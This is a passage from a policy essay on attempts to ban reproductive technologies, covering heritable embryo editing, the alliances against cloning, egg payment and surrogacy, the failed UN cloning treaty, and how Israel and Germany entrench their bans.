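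Embryo editing is also improving. In June 2026 researchers reported editing human embryos at the single-cell stage, which Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, says has broad implications. They used base editing, a newer method that often performs better than earlier forms of CRISPR. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) says it may make engineered embryos possible.

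Editing an embryo can still damage other genes, and the edit may not reach every cell. If doctors edit an embryo to prevent a liver disease but miss the cells that become the liver, the treatment fails. They can test a few cells from the embryo, but testing all of them would destroy it.

Demand for heritable genome editing is narrower than the publicity suggests. Most couples who might consider it can already use embryo testing instead, because it is very rare for every embryo to inherit a disorder. Editing for intelligence or athletic talent might attract more customers, but these traits depend on many genes as well as on upbringing, and nobody knows which combination of genes to change.

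Ordinary gene therapy, which repairs cells in a patient's body but leaves the eggs or sperm unchanged, could increase demand for heritable editing. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* notes that a growing number of patients owe their health to such treatments but could still pass the disease to their children. Those patients would have reason to trust gene editing, and they would make sympathetic witnesses before a legislature.

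Leaders in the gene-editing field have responded by asking for a ten-year suspension, twice the five years scientists proposed in 2019. Companies that treat existing patients have a commercial reason to support this, since another scandal over edited babies could damage their business. A suspension would give them time, but it also implies that the question will reopen in about 2035, when the technique will probably be safer and safety objections weaker.

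The objection that heritable editing imposes a permanent change on later generations may also weaken. The bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that new ways of reversing a genetic change challenge the case for prohibition, according to Bioengineer.org's *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical Barriers in Human Genetics* (2026). Habermas's worry would partly survive, because a daughter who could reverse her parents' choice would still have grown up with it.

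### Why cloning provoked more bans than editing

In the United States, legislators rushed to propose bans on cloning but have mostly relied on the budget clause to restrict editing. Cloning looked stranger because it involves no sexual reproduction and because people wrongly imagined that it would copy a whole person. An edited child still has two genetic parents.

Cloning also became part of the fight over embryo research, while gene editing mostly stayed out of it. By the time CRISPR arrived, researchers could edit reprogrammed stem cells without creating an embryo, so opponents of abortion had less reason to make editing a priority.

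If this explanation is right, the next reproductive techniques to be banned will be those that destroy many embryos. One candidate is in vitro gametogenesis, a method still under development that would turn ordinary body cells into eggs or sperm. A couple could then create hundreds of embryos, choose one for its genes and discard the rest.

The explanation also suggests that Congress might tolerate some editing. If it changed the budget clause to allow trials for serious diseases caused by a single gene, legislators would probably not rush to replace the clause with a ban. Enhancement would be harder for them to accept, but they could avoid debating it by keeping the clause. Michigan Public reports that some observers already expect the American rules to loosen, because the Trump administration favours deregulation and supports fertility treatment.

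### Whether timing or weak demand makes the difference

Weak demand seems to matter more than timing. Sweden's early attempts to ban blinding lasers failed because other governments did not believe the threat was real. The ban passed 22 years after the first proposal, when two companies were close to selling the weapons but no army relied on them. Diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons well before armies had many of them, but they have no treaty because the strongest military powers want to keep the option of using them. The prohibition on heritable genome editing came early and survives in most places, but demand is also weak because parents have a good alternative in embryo testing and doctors cannot yet promise that an edit will work.

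Timing still makes some difference when demand is moderate. The US Army had ordered only 20 rifle lasers when the Pentagon cancelled them. The Army would have fought harder for a weapon that thousands of soldiers had trained with. Under the existing rules on genome editing, companies such as Preventive must persuade legislators or move abroad. Without those rules, their opponents would have to close clinics that already had patients. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists human genetic engineering as a plausible case of resisted temptation that its researchers have not yet investigated. The rules will be properly tested only if editing becomes reliable, and an early ban gives its supporters some years to prepare for that.

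## Assembling support: the alliances against cloning, egg sales and surrogacy

Opponents of abortion led the American campaign against human cloning, but in 1998 they could not get a ban through the Senate on their own. By 2001, feminists, environmentalists and disability campaigners were also calling for a ban. Similar alliances have since campaigned against surrogacy and against paying women for their eggs.

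Brownsword calls such a coalition a dignitarian alliance, whose members agree that an act violates human dignity but disagree about why. The name fits some members better than others. Catholic teaching treats certain acts as wrong even when everyone involved consents, which is dignity as constraint. Many of the feminists object mainly that poor women have no real choice, which is closer to dignity as empowerment. Better pay and safer medicine might in principle answer their objection.

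### Why groups with opposed worldviews agreed

Anti-abortion groups wanted to protect the embryo. In National Journal's *What Cloning Has Wrought* (2001), Douglas Johnson of the National Right to Life Committee said his group's purpose was to oppose the destruction of embryos. Catholics object to surrogacy to protect the family as well as the embryo. In *Donum Vitae* (1987), which Catholic News Agency quotes, the Vatican called surrogate motherhood a failure "to meet the obligations of maternal love" and said it harms human dignity by dividing the physical, psychological and moral elements of a family.

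Feminist opponents of cloning focused on the women who would have to supply the eggs. Judy Norsigian, co-author of the women's health book *Our Bodies, Ourselves*, argued that cloning could develop only through "mass experimentation on women and children". *Odd-Couple Pairing in US Cloning Debate* (Abate, 2001) reported that others feared cloning would turn eggs and wombs into commodities. A French feminist coalition has made a similar case against surrogacy. In its charter, quoted in BioEdge's *Feminists call to abolish surrogacy in Europe*, the coalition accuses surrogacy of organising "a first and second class of human beings".

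People on the left and in the environmental movement worried about commercial control of life. The Nation's *Fusion Biopolitics*, from early 2002, objected that companies were already patenting cloned human embryos and that parents would soon buy children made to order. In *Cloning Creates Odd Bedfellows*, Weiss (2002) noticed that the environmentalists feared genetic enhancement, which they expected to come next, and never mentioned the welfare of embryos. Weiss pointed out that enhancement is a different technology and that Congress could ban it without banning cloning, but some activists thought they might not get another chance to change the direction of the science.

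Disability campaigners linked cloning to the history of eugenics. Andrew Imparato, president of the American Association of People with Disabilities, signed an open letter against cloning in March 2002. In the Center for Genetics and Society's *As Vote Nears, 100 Liberal Leaders and Experts Tell U.S. Senate* (2002), he said that eugenicists had long targeted disabled people for extinction, and that the money spent on "chasing genetic perfection" should go towards including them in society.

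### The American alliance against cloning

By the spring of 2002 the opponents of cloning had formed three groups, which kept in touch through email and small meetings, according to National Journal's *Cloning Begets Diverse Factions* (2002). One represented the anti-abortion organisations. Bill Kristol, a conservative magazine editor, led another. The third was a left-wing coalition that supported abortion rights. The National Right to Life Committee kept a low profile so that the left-wing groups could approach liberal senators. Richard Doerflinger, who worked for the Catholic bishops, valued these allies because their case against cloning "does not rely on the pro-life argument".

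Weldon's ban on making any cloned embryo had already passed the House of Representatives in July 2001, with the votes of 200 Republicans, 63 Democrats and two independents. The Washington Examiner's *Strange Clonefellows* counted 21 supporters of the ban who had voted for abortion rights at least three-quarters of the time. The public also seemed to favor a ban. In a Gallup poll of 1,012 adults that May, 89 percent said the cloning of humans should not be allowed, though a question about "humans" reveals little about their views on cloned embryos in a laboratory.

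In January 2002 Jeremy Rifkin, a prominent critic of biotechnology, published a statement supporting the wider ban, signed by 68 people, most of them on the left. Senator Sam Brownback, who sponsored the Senate version of Weldon's bill, was soon citing his environmentalist allies on television. The National Right to Life Committee claimed the support of women's health and environmental organisations in its advertisements.

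Several of Rifkin's signatories then backed out. The American Prospect's *Sins of Petition* is openly hostile to the ban, but it quotes them by name. The historian Howard Zinn asked the magazine to explain the difference between stem cells and cloned embryos, then said he regretted signing. Quentin Young, a former president of the American Public Health Association, said he had misread the statement, and signed a petition defending research cloning. Norsigian and others moved to the Center for Genetics and Society's letter, which called for a permanent ban on cloned children but only a moratorium on cloned embryos. That letter also lost signatories, including Michael Walzer, the editor of *Dissent*, who had known what he was signing but decided that it "seemed to bring us too close to Senator Brownback's position".

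Some of these people had been careless. Walzer withdrew because of who else was involved, which is more worrying for anyone building such an alliance. Richard Hayes, who ran the Center, told Weiss that when liberals saw religious conservatives opposing cloning, their first thought was "If they're for it then we must be against it!"

Supporters of research cloning also had an alliance, the Coalition for the Advancement of Medical Research, which brought together about 70 patients' groups, universities and companies. People with Parkinson's disease, diabetes or paralysis hoped that stem cells from cloned embryos would repair their bodies. Nobody had shown that this would work, but the patients were persuasive witnesses. Senator Zell Miller said he supported research cloning because his son had diabetes. Forty Nobel laureates also supported it (Congressional Research Service, 2002). Many of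 the laureates had business interests, and Columbia University had earned at least $270 million from its technology since 1982. But the patients' case did not depend on anyone's profits, and several senators found it hard to tell a sick person that an ethical principle came first.

The loss of supporters on the left probably did not decide the outcome. In August 2001, months before Rifkin's statement, National Journal had already called a broad ban unlikely to pass the Democratic Senate. The ban's breadth hurt its chances more. Weiss believed that Congress would almost certainly have banned cloning babies if that had been the only question, but such a ban would not have saved the embryos that the anti-abortion groups wanted to protect.

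### Paying women for eggs

A woman who provides eggs for research injects hormones to ripen many eggs at once, and a doctor then removes them surgically. In March 2006 a campaign called Hands Off Our Ovaries set out to unite "pro-life and pro-choice women" against this practice, according to the Center for Bioethics and Culture's *Chicks Protect Their Eggs* (2006).

California had already restricted payment to egg donors in 2004, when voters approved a measure that provided $3 billion for stem cell research and limited egg donors in that research to their expenses, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature (2016). In 2006 the state extended the rule to other medical research. California Legislature's *SB 1260* justified the extension by citing the danger that researchers would exploit women's reproductive capabilities "for commercial gain".

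The supporters of these limits wanted different things. The Pro-Choice Alliance for Responsible Research, quoted in California Stem Cell Report (2007), asked scientists to put off collecting eggs until they understood the risks to women, which would have made any restriction a moratorium based on risk. Religious opponents wanted to stop embryo research altogether, and they found the argument about risks to women useful. In First Things' *The Time Has Come to Outlaw Human Cloning*, the conservative writer Wesley J. Smith added the protection of women to his case for a complete ban.

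In 2006, the evangelical organisation Focus on the Family reprinted feminist warnings about egg extraction in a brochure against a Missouri stem cell initiative. Jesudason and Norsigian (2006), in *Groups' focus is safety of egg donors*, replied that they were "dismayed". They supported most embryonic stem cell research as long as it protected the health of the women providing eggs, and they rejected nearly everything else Focus on the Family stood for.

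Opponents of California's payment ban also argued on behalf of women. A repeal bill from the California Legislature (2013) described women as "competent and able to make decisions for themselves". That bill and another in 2016 failed, but a third became law in 2019 with the support of the fertility industry's professional association. The new law, *Reproductive health and research* (California Legislature, 2019), required researchers to compensate egg providers for their time and discomfort, as they would any other research participant. Legislators argued mainly that the feared exploitation had not appeared in states that allowed payment, and that few women took part without payment, which held back research that might make fertility treatment safer.

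In Biopolitical Times' *We're a Disability Rights Organization, and We Oppose AB 922*, the lawyer Silvia Yee answered that nobody had shown those other states were looking for exploitation. She also objected that the industry had done almost no research on egg donors' health in the 13 years since the ban. Both points are fair, and they leave open whether donors were exploited or harmed.

The new law had an expiry date, and the ban on payment came back automatically on 1 January 2024. FindLaw's *California Code, Health and Safety Code* shows it still in force two years later. Because the legislators had put the time limit on the exception and kept the ban as the default, supporters of payment would have had to win a second time to keep it legal. A drafter who has to concede an exception could give it an expiry date too.

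The ban on paying for research eggs has lasted partly because it is narrow. Fertility clinics can still pay for eggs, although the extraction is just as unpleasant for the woman when the eggs go to an infertile couple. This exemption is hard to reconcile with the ban's stated reason, but it meant that campaigners didn't have to fight people who wanted children. Demand from researchers had also weakened. According to the 2019 law, legislators had acted when everyone expected stem cell research to need large numbers of eggs.

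### The campaign against surrogacy

On 3 March 2023, lawyers, doctors, psychologists and others met in Casablanca and called on every country to abolish surrogacy. BioEdge's *Experts from 75 countries call for the abolition of surrogacy* explains that they chose Morocco because it bans the practice completely. They rejected regulation and made no exception for unpaid surrogacy. They also published a draft treaty, according to Catholic News Agency's *International group launches proposal to ban surrogacy worldwide* (2023).

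According to National Catholic Register's *How Extreme Progressivism Is Fostering Feminists’ Unlikely Alliances With Christians and Conservatives*, most of the initiators of the Casablanca Declaration were committed Christians. They nonetheless chose an atheist and feminist, Olivia Maurel, as their spokeswoman. Maurel was born to a surrogate mother in Kentucky and attributes years of addiction and several suicide attempts to being separated from her. At the group's 2024 conference in Rome, the Swedish author Kajsa Ekis Ekman joked that if Catholics, Protestants, feminists and Marxists all agree on something, "you know it's bad". A signatory who described the event in The Federalist admitted that the groups agreed on nothing else.

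The Casablanca Declaration's *Submission to the Australian Law Reform Commission* (2025) lists six objections to surrogacy, based on dignity, equality between men and women, trafficking, the child's best interests, eugenics and violence against women. A supporter needs to accept only one of them.

The campaign gained an important ally in July 2025 in Reem Alsalem, an independent expert who advises governments as the UN's special rapporteur on violence against women and girls. In *The different manifestations of violence against women and girls*, Alsalem (2025) recommended a binding treaty against surrogacy in all its forms. Until governments agree on one, she wants national laws to follow the Nordic approach to prostitution by punishing clients, clinics and agencies but not surrogate mothers. That October she told reporters that surrogacy "must be abolished" (UNifeed, *UN / Surrogacy Gender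 Violence*, 2025).

Alsalem makes two arguments about consent. She compares surrogacy to slavery and trafficking, where the victim's agreement makes no legal difference. She also argues that many surrogates are poor, badly informed or bound by contracts they cannot read, and that they have reportedly received as little as a tenth of what the client pays. A country could try to answer the second argument by requiring higher fees and independent lawyers. Alsalem replies that the evidence does not show that regulation reduces the harm, but her evidence against surrogacy is also thin. She says there are few reliable published sources, and many of her footnotes cite submissions from groups that want a ban. She questions the methods of a study that found no change in surrogates' well-being after ten years, yet accepts without comment a study of 50 Indian women that found more depression.

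People who want children through surrogacy have a strong case. Alsalem acknowledges that surrogacy and adoption are the main ways for two men to become parents, and only surrogacy is likely to give them a genetic link to the child. Many infertile couples want that link too. She also accepts that some surrogates are well educated, financially secure and content with what they did. In IPS's *New Report Investigates Violence Against Women and Girls Through Surrogacy* (2025), critics of her report said that a blanket ban could hurt the women it is meant to protect.

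Governments have started to join the campaign. In June 2026 Italy and Chile led a group of states that called for an international moratorium on surrogacy. ADF International's *Landmark Declaration Calls for International Moratorium on Surrogacy* (2026) reports that the Holy See helped host the launch, and that more than 220 organisations from 40 countries had endorsed an earlier letter asking for international action.

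### What held the alliances together

An alliance is helped when its members all ask for the same law. The American opponents of cloning never did, because the anti-abortion groups wanted a permanent ban on cloned embryos and most of the left wanted a moratorium. Weiss asked what would end such a moratorium. He recalled a 1970s rule that required a special ethics board to approve federal money for embryo research. The government disbanded the board in 1980 and did not renew it, so the rule in effect banned funding. Supporters of research therefore had good reason to suspect that a moratorium would become permanent. The states behind the 2026 declaration on surrogacy have avoided this disagreement by describing their moratorium as a step towards abolition.

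An alliance also lasts longer if its ban does not threaten something half its members want to keep. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies* observes that France, Germany and Canada banned the creation of cloned embryos without restricting abortion, and that many feminists there supported the bans. In the United States, where abortion was already the main dispute, many women's groups refused to ally with people who wanted to outlaw it.

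The campaign against surrogacy contains the same disagreement. *Feminists Groups Criticize UN on Gender Ideology and Surrogacy*, published by the Catholic lobbying group C-Fam, notes that Alsalem defends abortion as a right but took part in a Vatican conference on surrogacy. She and her Catholic allies can both condemn a contract that forces a surrogate to have an abortion, so they have not had to argue about whether abortion is a right.

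Opponents of surrogacy may find in vitro fertilisation a harder issue to avoid, because most surrogates now carry an embryo made from other people's eggs and sperm. *The New Abortion* (Fox and Ziegler, 2025) reports that the technique accounts for nearly one in forty American births, and that major religious groups have condemned it in the fights that began in 2024. If the religious opponents of surrogacy start campaigning against fertility treatment in general, they will probably lose their secular allies and face opposition from far more parents.

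The alliance against surrogacy has not yet faced a choice like the one that defeated the opponents of cloning. Sooner or later, a government is likely to propose a treaty that bans only paid surrogacy. Campaigners who mainly worry that surrogacy exploits poor women could accept that as most of what they wanted. Those who believe surrogacy always deprives a child of its mother would have to decide whether to vote against it.

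## Seeking a worldwide ban: cloning at the United Nations and UNESCO

Two worldwide organisations took a position against human cloning in 1997, the year Dolly the sheep was announced. On 11 November, the members of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted the Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights. Its Article 11 rules out practices "contrary to human dignity" and gives reproductive cloning as the only example. The World Health Organization passed resolutions against cloning in 1997 and 1998. The 1998 resolution called the copying of human individuals "ethically unacceptable and contrary to human dignity and integrity" and urged states to prohibit it (quoted in UNESCO's *Report of the Working Group of IBC on Human Cloning and International Governance*, 2008).

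None of these texts was legally binding. The Council of Europe's 1998 protocol was binding, but only on states that ratified it. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) reports that 23 of the Council's 47 members had done so. Anyone who wanted a binding worldwide ban needed a new treaty.

### How a treaty became a declaration

In August 2001, France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to take up a convention against reproductive cloning that left out research cloning. The Assembly set up a committee that December. According to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning of Human Beings* (2002), the committee first met in February 2002 and began with a day of briefings from experts in genetics and bioethics. Its first task was to agree on a mandate, meaning what the treaty should cover. States argued about that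 for almost three years and never began negotiating the treaty.

By the autumn of 2003, the United Nations had two rival proposals. Costa Rica, the United States and 43 other countries wanted a convention against all human cloning, including cloning embryos for research. Belgium, Britain, China, Japan and ten others wanted a convention that banned reproductive cloning and let each state ban, suspend or regulate other forms of human cloning.

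On 6 November 2003, before the Assembly's legal committee could vote on either draft, Iran moved to postpone the subject for two years on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference. Belgium supported the delay because it thought a vote on either draft would be divisive. Uganda, which belonged to the Islamic Conference but also sponsored the total ban, opposed the motion. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. According to a United Nations press release, Nigeria's delegate recalled with irritation that the committee had already deferred the question for one year, and asked what was "magical" about two. In December the full Assembly put cloning back on the agenda for 2004 despite the committee's recommendation.

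The arguments had hardly changed when the debate resumed that October. Costa Rica's foreign minister, Roberto Tovar, said that research cloning created embryos in order to destroy them, and that it would give unscrupulous scientists what they needed to try to produce a cloned baby. Portugal's delegate thought nobody could enforce a rule that allowed cloned embryos for only five or six days. The British ambassador, Emyr Jones Parry, said that his country would neither help to negotiate a total ban nor sign one. China dropped its objection to including rules on research cloning in the treaty, which it called an important concession (United Nations, 2004). Singapore's delegate blamed the deadlock on the "all-or-nothing attitude" of the states that wanted a total ban.

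Costa Rica's proposal had 62 co-sponsors by November, and Belgium's had about 22. CBS News' *U.N. Gives Up Global Cloning Ban* reports that supporters of the total ban believed they could win a vote to start drafting their treaty, but did not expect to defeat a motion for another year's delay, which Belgium was threatening to make. On 19 November both sides gave up on a treaty and agreed to work on a non-binding declaration based on a text Italy had offered. The Belgian diplomat Marc Pecsteen said in Times Higher Education's *UN treaty on human cloning proves unattainable* (2004) that the aim was now to find "some general language" acceptable to everyone.

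### One word and three amendments

General language was just as hard to agree on. Italy's text called on states to prohibit the creation of "human life" through cloning. Belgium wanted "human being" instead, because many people accept that an embryo is human life but not that it is a human being. Costa Rica's ambassador told reporters that the only alternative to "life" was "embryo", which would have been worse for Belgium.

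A working group met for three days in February 2005 and failed to reach consensus. Its chairman withdrew his compromise text, and Honduras reintroduced it as its own. According to the UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the 28th meeting* (2005), Belgium then proposed three changes. The committee agreed to quote UNESCO's Article 11 in the preamble but refused to delete a paragraph about protecting human life in the life sciences generally. It also rejected, by three votes, an amendment to make the main paragraph call for a ban on reproductive cloning by name before dealing with other kinds.

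Four years after France and Germany asked for a ban on reproductive cloning, the committee refused to name the practice in the paragraph that called for a ban, although nobody there had defended it. Honduras and Costa Rica objected that amendments would upset a text already as close to consensus as states were likely to get. France and Germany, which had started the process, also split in the votes.

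| Date | Question | For–against–abstaining | United States | Britain | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2003 | Postpone for two years | 80–79–15 | Against | For | For | For |
| 18 February 2005 | Quote Article 11 in the preamble | 59–47–41 | Against | For | For | For |
| 18 February 2005 | Name reproductive cloning in the main paragraph | 52–55–42 | Against | For | For | Abstained |
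| 18 February 2005 | Recommend the declaration | 71–35–43 | For | Against | Against | For |
| 8 March 2005 | Adopt the declaration | 84–34–37 | For | Against | Against | For |

Only 84 of the UN's 191 members voted in favour in March, although seven more delegations said afterwards that they had meant to. Many Islamic countries abstained. Turkey had said on their behalf in February that a declaration on this subject would be valuable only if every state approved it.

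### What "inasmuch as" means

The main paragraph of the UN General Assembly's *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) calls for states to prohibit "all forms of human cloning inasmuch as they are incompatible with human ...", but "inasmuch as" has two meanings.

It can mean "because". The paragraph then states that all human cloning violates dignity and calls on every country to ban it, in laboratories as well as clinics. The American delegate and campaigners read it this way. C-Fam's *UN General Assembly Calls on Nations to Ban All Forms of Human Cloning* announced a "historic pro-life victory".

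"Inasmuch as" can also mean "to the extent that". On this reading, states have to ban only the forms of cloning that violate dignity, and the paragraph doesn't specify which forms those are. Russia's delegate voted for the text on this understanding. He said the text struck the right balance, because states would prohibit reproductive cloning but could still permit research cloning under suitable laws.

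Most opponents thought the second reading was possible but didn't trust others to adopt it. Britain voted against the text because others might interpret it as a call for a total ban, and China, Japan and France gave much the same reason. Jones Parry called it "an ambiguous declaration which may sow confusion", according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non binding human cloning ban*. China's delegate also complained that the Chinese version mistranslated "inasmuch as".

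Even on Russia's reading, each state is asked to ban whatever it already thought was wrong, because the test depends on what the state counts as "human life". A government that considers a five-day embryo to be human life has to conclude that research cloning fails the test, since the research destroys the embryo, but other governments can conclude that it passes. South Korea's delegate argued that research cloning could even enhance human dignity by relieving the suffering of millions of patients.

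Reproductive cloning is the one case that both readings cover, thanks to Belgium's successful amendment. The preamble recalls that Article 11 treats the practice as contrary to human dignity, so no state could plausibly claim that the main paragraph excludes it. But this was the only point on which everyone had agreed, and a reader has to combine the preamble with the main paragraph to find it.

### Votes and national policies

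The delegates' explanations show that countries' votes did not reliably reflect their own laws. Norway prohibited all human cloning but voted against the Declaration because it saw no merit in a non-binding text that lacked consensus. Canada had the same prohibition and also voted against, objecting that the wording strayed into reproductive rights. France had banned both reproductive and research cloning a few months earlier, but would not support a statement that might condemn research cloning in other countries.

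Others said they would carry on as before. Britain said the Declaration would not affect its approach to stem cell research, and urged every state to follow it in outlawing reproductive cloning. Japan said it would keep to its July 2004 decision to allow cloned embryos for research under strict conditions. Belgium said it had no intention of reconsidering its law. China did not regard the text as binding, and said it would go on opposing reproductive cloning and strictly controlling research.

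Germany voted in favour, but its delegate noted that the text had not won the support of even half of the membership and said that this was not a day to celebrate, according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005).

### What the Declaration changed

The Declaration calls on states to pass national laws "without delay". Several legislated in the next few years, but they seem to have followed their own plans. Brazil, which had voted against the Declaration, banned human cloning 16 days after the Assembly's vote, through a bill that its parliament was already debating in February. The Czech Republic, which had also voted against, made reproductive cloning a crime in 2006. Chile, which had voted in favour, banned cloning for any purpose, also in 2006, which is consistent with the Declaration having had some influence.

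Australia is the clearest evidence against such influence. It voted for the Declaration in March 2005, but in December 2006 it changed its law to let scientists create cloned embryos under licence. The United States had urged other countries to legislate, yet Congress passed no ban of its own.

The survey of national cloning laws in UNESCO's 2008 report lists a 2001 Buenos Aires law that adopts the 1997 UNESCO declaration as a guide for genetic research, so a non-binding text can become part of local law. The entries for Brazil, Chile, the Czech Republic and Australia contain no similar reference to the 2005 Declaration. This is weak evidence, since the survey summarises the main provisions and might omit a mention in a preamble. No one has reported a laboratory that stopped work because of the 2005 Declaration.

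The Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005* calls the Declaration "of little consequence". The Center wanted a worldwide ban on reproductive cloning and had good reason to play up anything the UN produced, which makes its judgement somewhat more credible. The Declaration was symbolic by the test used for national bans.

The existing declaration may also have hindered a better agreement. UNESCO's ethics programme had until then preferred declarations, which are usually quicker to draft than conventions and more likely to win consensus. Langlois points out that UNESCO could not take this route for cloning because a declaration already existed. That left only a convention, which is much harder to get.

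### UNESCO's attempts at a convention

In 2008 UNESCO asked a small working group whether anything had changed enough to justify another attempt at a worldwide ban. The group belonged to the International Bioethics Committee, whose 36 members are independent experts. A separate committee, made up of 36 states, reviews the experts' advice, and governments make the final decision.

The working group thought a great deal had changed. For example, reprogrammed cells might one day make reproductive cloning possible without a cloned embryo. The group concluded that states would never agree about the moral status of the embryo and should stop trying. It recommended a binding convention that covered reproductive cloning but not research cloning.

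The group also suggested redefining reproductive cloning as any technical manipulation of a human embryo, outside regulated fertility treatment, that includes implanting it in a womb. This would have covered embryo splitting and reprogrammed cells. Read literally, it would also have covered a gene-edited embryo, even if it was not a copy of anyone.

Governments were unenthusiastic. Many participants at the next meeting saw no sign that states had changed their positions since 2005 and feared another round of the same quarrel. The working group backed down in 2009 and proposed more international dialogue. In 2010 it changed its mind again and called for a convention or a moratorium. Langlois, who attended the meetings, writes that the American delegation was perplexed to see the idea return. Germany and Brazil also preferred to leave things as they were. One expert asked the two countries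 why a convention was premature in 2010 if it had been timely in 2001.

By 2011 the experts were divided as well. Some doubted that the psychological burden on a clone was a strong enough objection to reproductive cloning, and others saw no point in continuing while governments disagreed. Some wanted to vote on the group's final statement, but the chairman refused because the committee had always worked by consensus. The public session on cloning at that meeting lasted little more than an hour. UNESCO then dropped the subject, apart from asking a few experts to watch for new developments.

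The idea of a ban came up again in 2014, in a wider review of genetics and human rights. The experts' report of October 2015 listed a binding ban on reproductive cloning first among its recommendations to governments. This time the states' committee, which had reviewed a draft in July, called the recommendations "pertinent and timely". Langlois suggests that the successful cloning of human embryos in 2013 may have made the danger seem more real, or that longer discussions may have helped. But the experts' programme for 2016–2017 did not mention cloning, and when Langlois wrote in March 2017 UNESCO had made no move towards a treaty.

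Langlois partly blames the procedure. A strict rule of consensus gave every expert a veto, and short formal sessions encouraged delegates to repeat fixed positions. She would prefer workshops where countries compare their laws and make voluntary pledges, as they do on climate change. Such workshops might well help a government that has no cloning law and wants a model. But procedure is a less convincing explanation for the lack of a treaty, because the experts and the states' committee did agree in 2015 and still nothing followed.

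### Why agreement on reproductive cloning was not enough

Having no treaty was the second choice of both sides and the only outcome that neither would fight to prevent, which helps explain why the negotiations ended without one. Costa Rica and its allies most wanted a ban on all cloning. They feared that a treaty against reproductive cloning alone would imply that research cloning was acceptable, so many of them preferred no treaty to a narrow one. In November 2004 an American spokesman called the absence of any UN action to endorse cloning a "moderate success". The supporters of research cloning most wanted the narrow ban, but they preferred no treaty to a total ban.

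Refusing the narrow ban did not protect any embryos, because without a treaty laboratories were as free to clone them as before. Costa Rica's side could answer, correctly, that research cloning would spread the skills needed to clone a baby. It could also argue that a UN text accepting research cloning would be hard to reverse later.

A majority vote could not impose a ban on every country, because a treaty binds only the states that join it. If Costa Rica had won its vote, the Assembly would have drafted a total ban that Britain had already promised not to sign, and Belgium warned that other countries with the scientific capacity to clone would stay out too. The supporters of the narrow ban could have made a treaty among themselves, as members of the Council of Europe had done, but they would probably have gained little. Many of them already had national laws against reproductive cloning,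 and the states most likely to refuse to join had no intention of cloning anyone.

There was also no emergency, since nobody could yet clone a human and delay would do little harm. Delegates kept calling a ban urgent, and some mentioned the scientists who had promised to clone a baby. Yet they postponed the question in November 2003, less than a year after Clonaid announced the birth of Eve.

The narrow treaty might have failed even with better drafting. France and Germany first proposed leaving research cloning out, and Belgium later offered to include it while expressly allowing any state to ban it. Supporters of a total ban rejected both proposals.

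## Making a ban hard to repeal: German, Swiss and European law

No worldwide treaty forbids cloning, so a country that wants a lasting ban has to rely mainly on its own law and on regional agreements. It can try to entrench the ban, which means putting it where an ordinary majority cannot repeal it. The table lists arrangements roughly from easiest to hardest to undo.

| Legal rank | Example | How to undo it |
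|---|---|---|
| Law with an expiry date | Israel's ban on cloning | Do nothing until it expires |
| Ordinary statute | Germany's Embryo Protection Act | Win a vote in parliament |
| Constitution | Article 119 of the Swiss constitution | Win a majority of voters and of cantons |
| Treaty | The European cloning protocol | Give notice and leave |
| Unamendable principle | Article 1 of Germany's Basic Law | Replace the constitution, or persuade judges to read it differently |

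Treaties have no single place in this order. A state can leave the cloning protocol faster than Switzerland could organise a referendum, but the European Union could change its Charter of Fundamental Rights only if every member state agreed.

### Israel's expiring ban

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, banned human cloning on 29 December 1998, but only for five years. The vote was unanimous, according to BioWorld, and the bill's sponsor, Hagai Merom, said that reports about Dolly prompted him to propose it. The Knesset's *Prohibition of Genetic Intervention (Human Cloning and Genetic Manipulation of Reproductive Cells)* (1999) also forbids creating a person from eggs or sperm with permanent, deliberate genetic changes. It cites human dignity, but it also describes the ban as a chance to assess public policy. The health minister can permit some kinds of genetic modification that would not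 harm dignity, but cannot permit cloning.

The Knesset has renewed the ban five times, in 2004, 2009, 2016, 2020 and 2024. *The Status of Legal Provisions Prohibiting Cloning* (2009), by the Knesset Research and Information Center, records that several members introduced bills to remove the time limit. Siegel-Itzkovich reported in The Jerusalem Post that scientists persuaded legislators not to make the law permanent in 2009. The scientists warned that researchers would avoid even medical work on cloning, for fear that a later prohibition would stop them halfway. Meir Sheetrit, a Knesset member, said that cloning people would be wrong even if it became safe, yet he expected the Knesset to look at the matter again. His position shows that a ban based on dignity can be temporary, though this is unusual.

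Each renewal has let the Knesset correct the definition. In 2016 it voted 31–2 for a version covering any cloning technique, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset passes law against human cloning for next 4 years*. In the Government of Israel's *Prohibition of Genetic Intervention Bill* (2024), ministers proposed covering genetically modified cells other than eggs and sperm, because scientists might one day make a person from them. They asked to extend the ban to 31 May 2029 and argued against a permanent law because an acceptable new method might appear within four or five years.

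Frequent revision can introduce mistakes into a law as well as correct them. The Knesset amended the law that May, and six weeks later its science committee discussed embryo models that the Weizmann Institute had made from reprogrammed cells. The Knesset's *Protocol No. 38 of the Science and Technology Committee* (2024) records that the committee's legal adviser understood the new wording to forbid such work, although she said nobody had wanted to stop it.

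Legislators can also miss the deadline. The 2004 extension ran out before the Knesset passed the next one in October 2009, so for some months nobody could have been punished for cloning, though no one is known to have tried it. The manager of Israel's national committee on medical experiments told the Knesset in 2024 that she did not expect cloning to start if the law lapsed, but that a lapse would be improper. Her committee now begins its review a year before the law expires. A drafter who accepts an expiry date should copy that arrangement, or the ban may disappear, as Louisiana's did.

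### Germany: an unamendable principle and an ordinary statute

Article 1 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, declares human dignity inviolable and makes respecting and protecting it "the duty of all state authority" (English text on Legislationline). *Inviolable*, published by Tatsachen über Deutschland, explains that a two-thirds majority in both chambers of parliament can amend most of the Basic Law. But Article 79(3), known as the eternity clause, forbids any amendment that affects the principles in Article 1 or in Article 20, which covers democracy and the rule of law. The Basic Law's drafters had seen the Nazis use legal means to dismantle the Weimar Republic.

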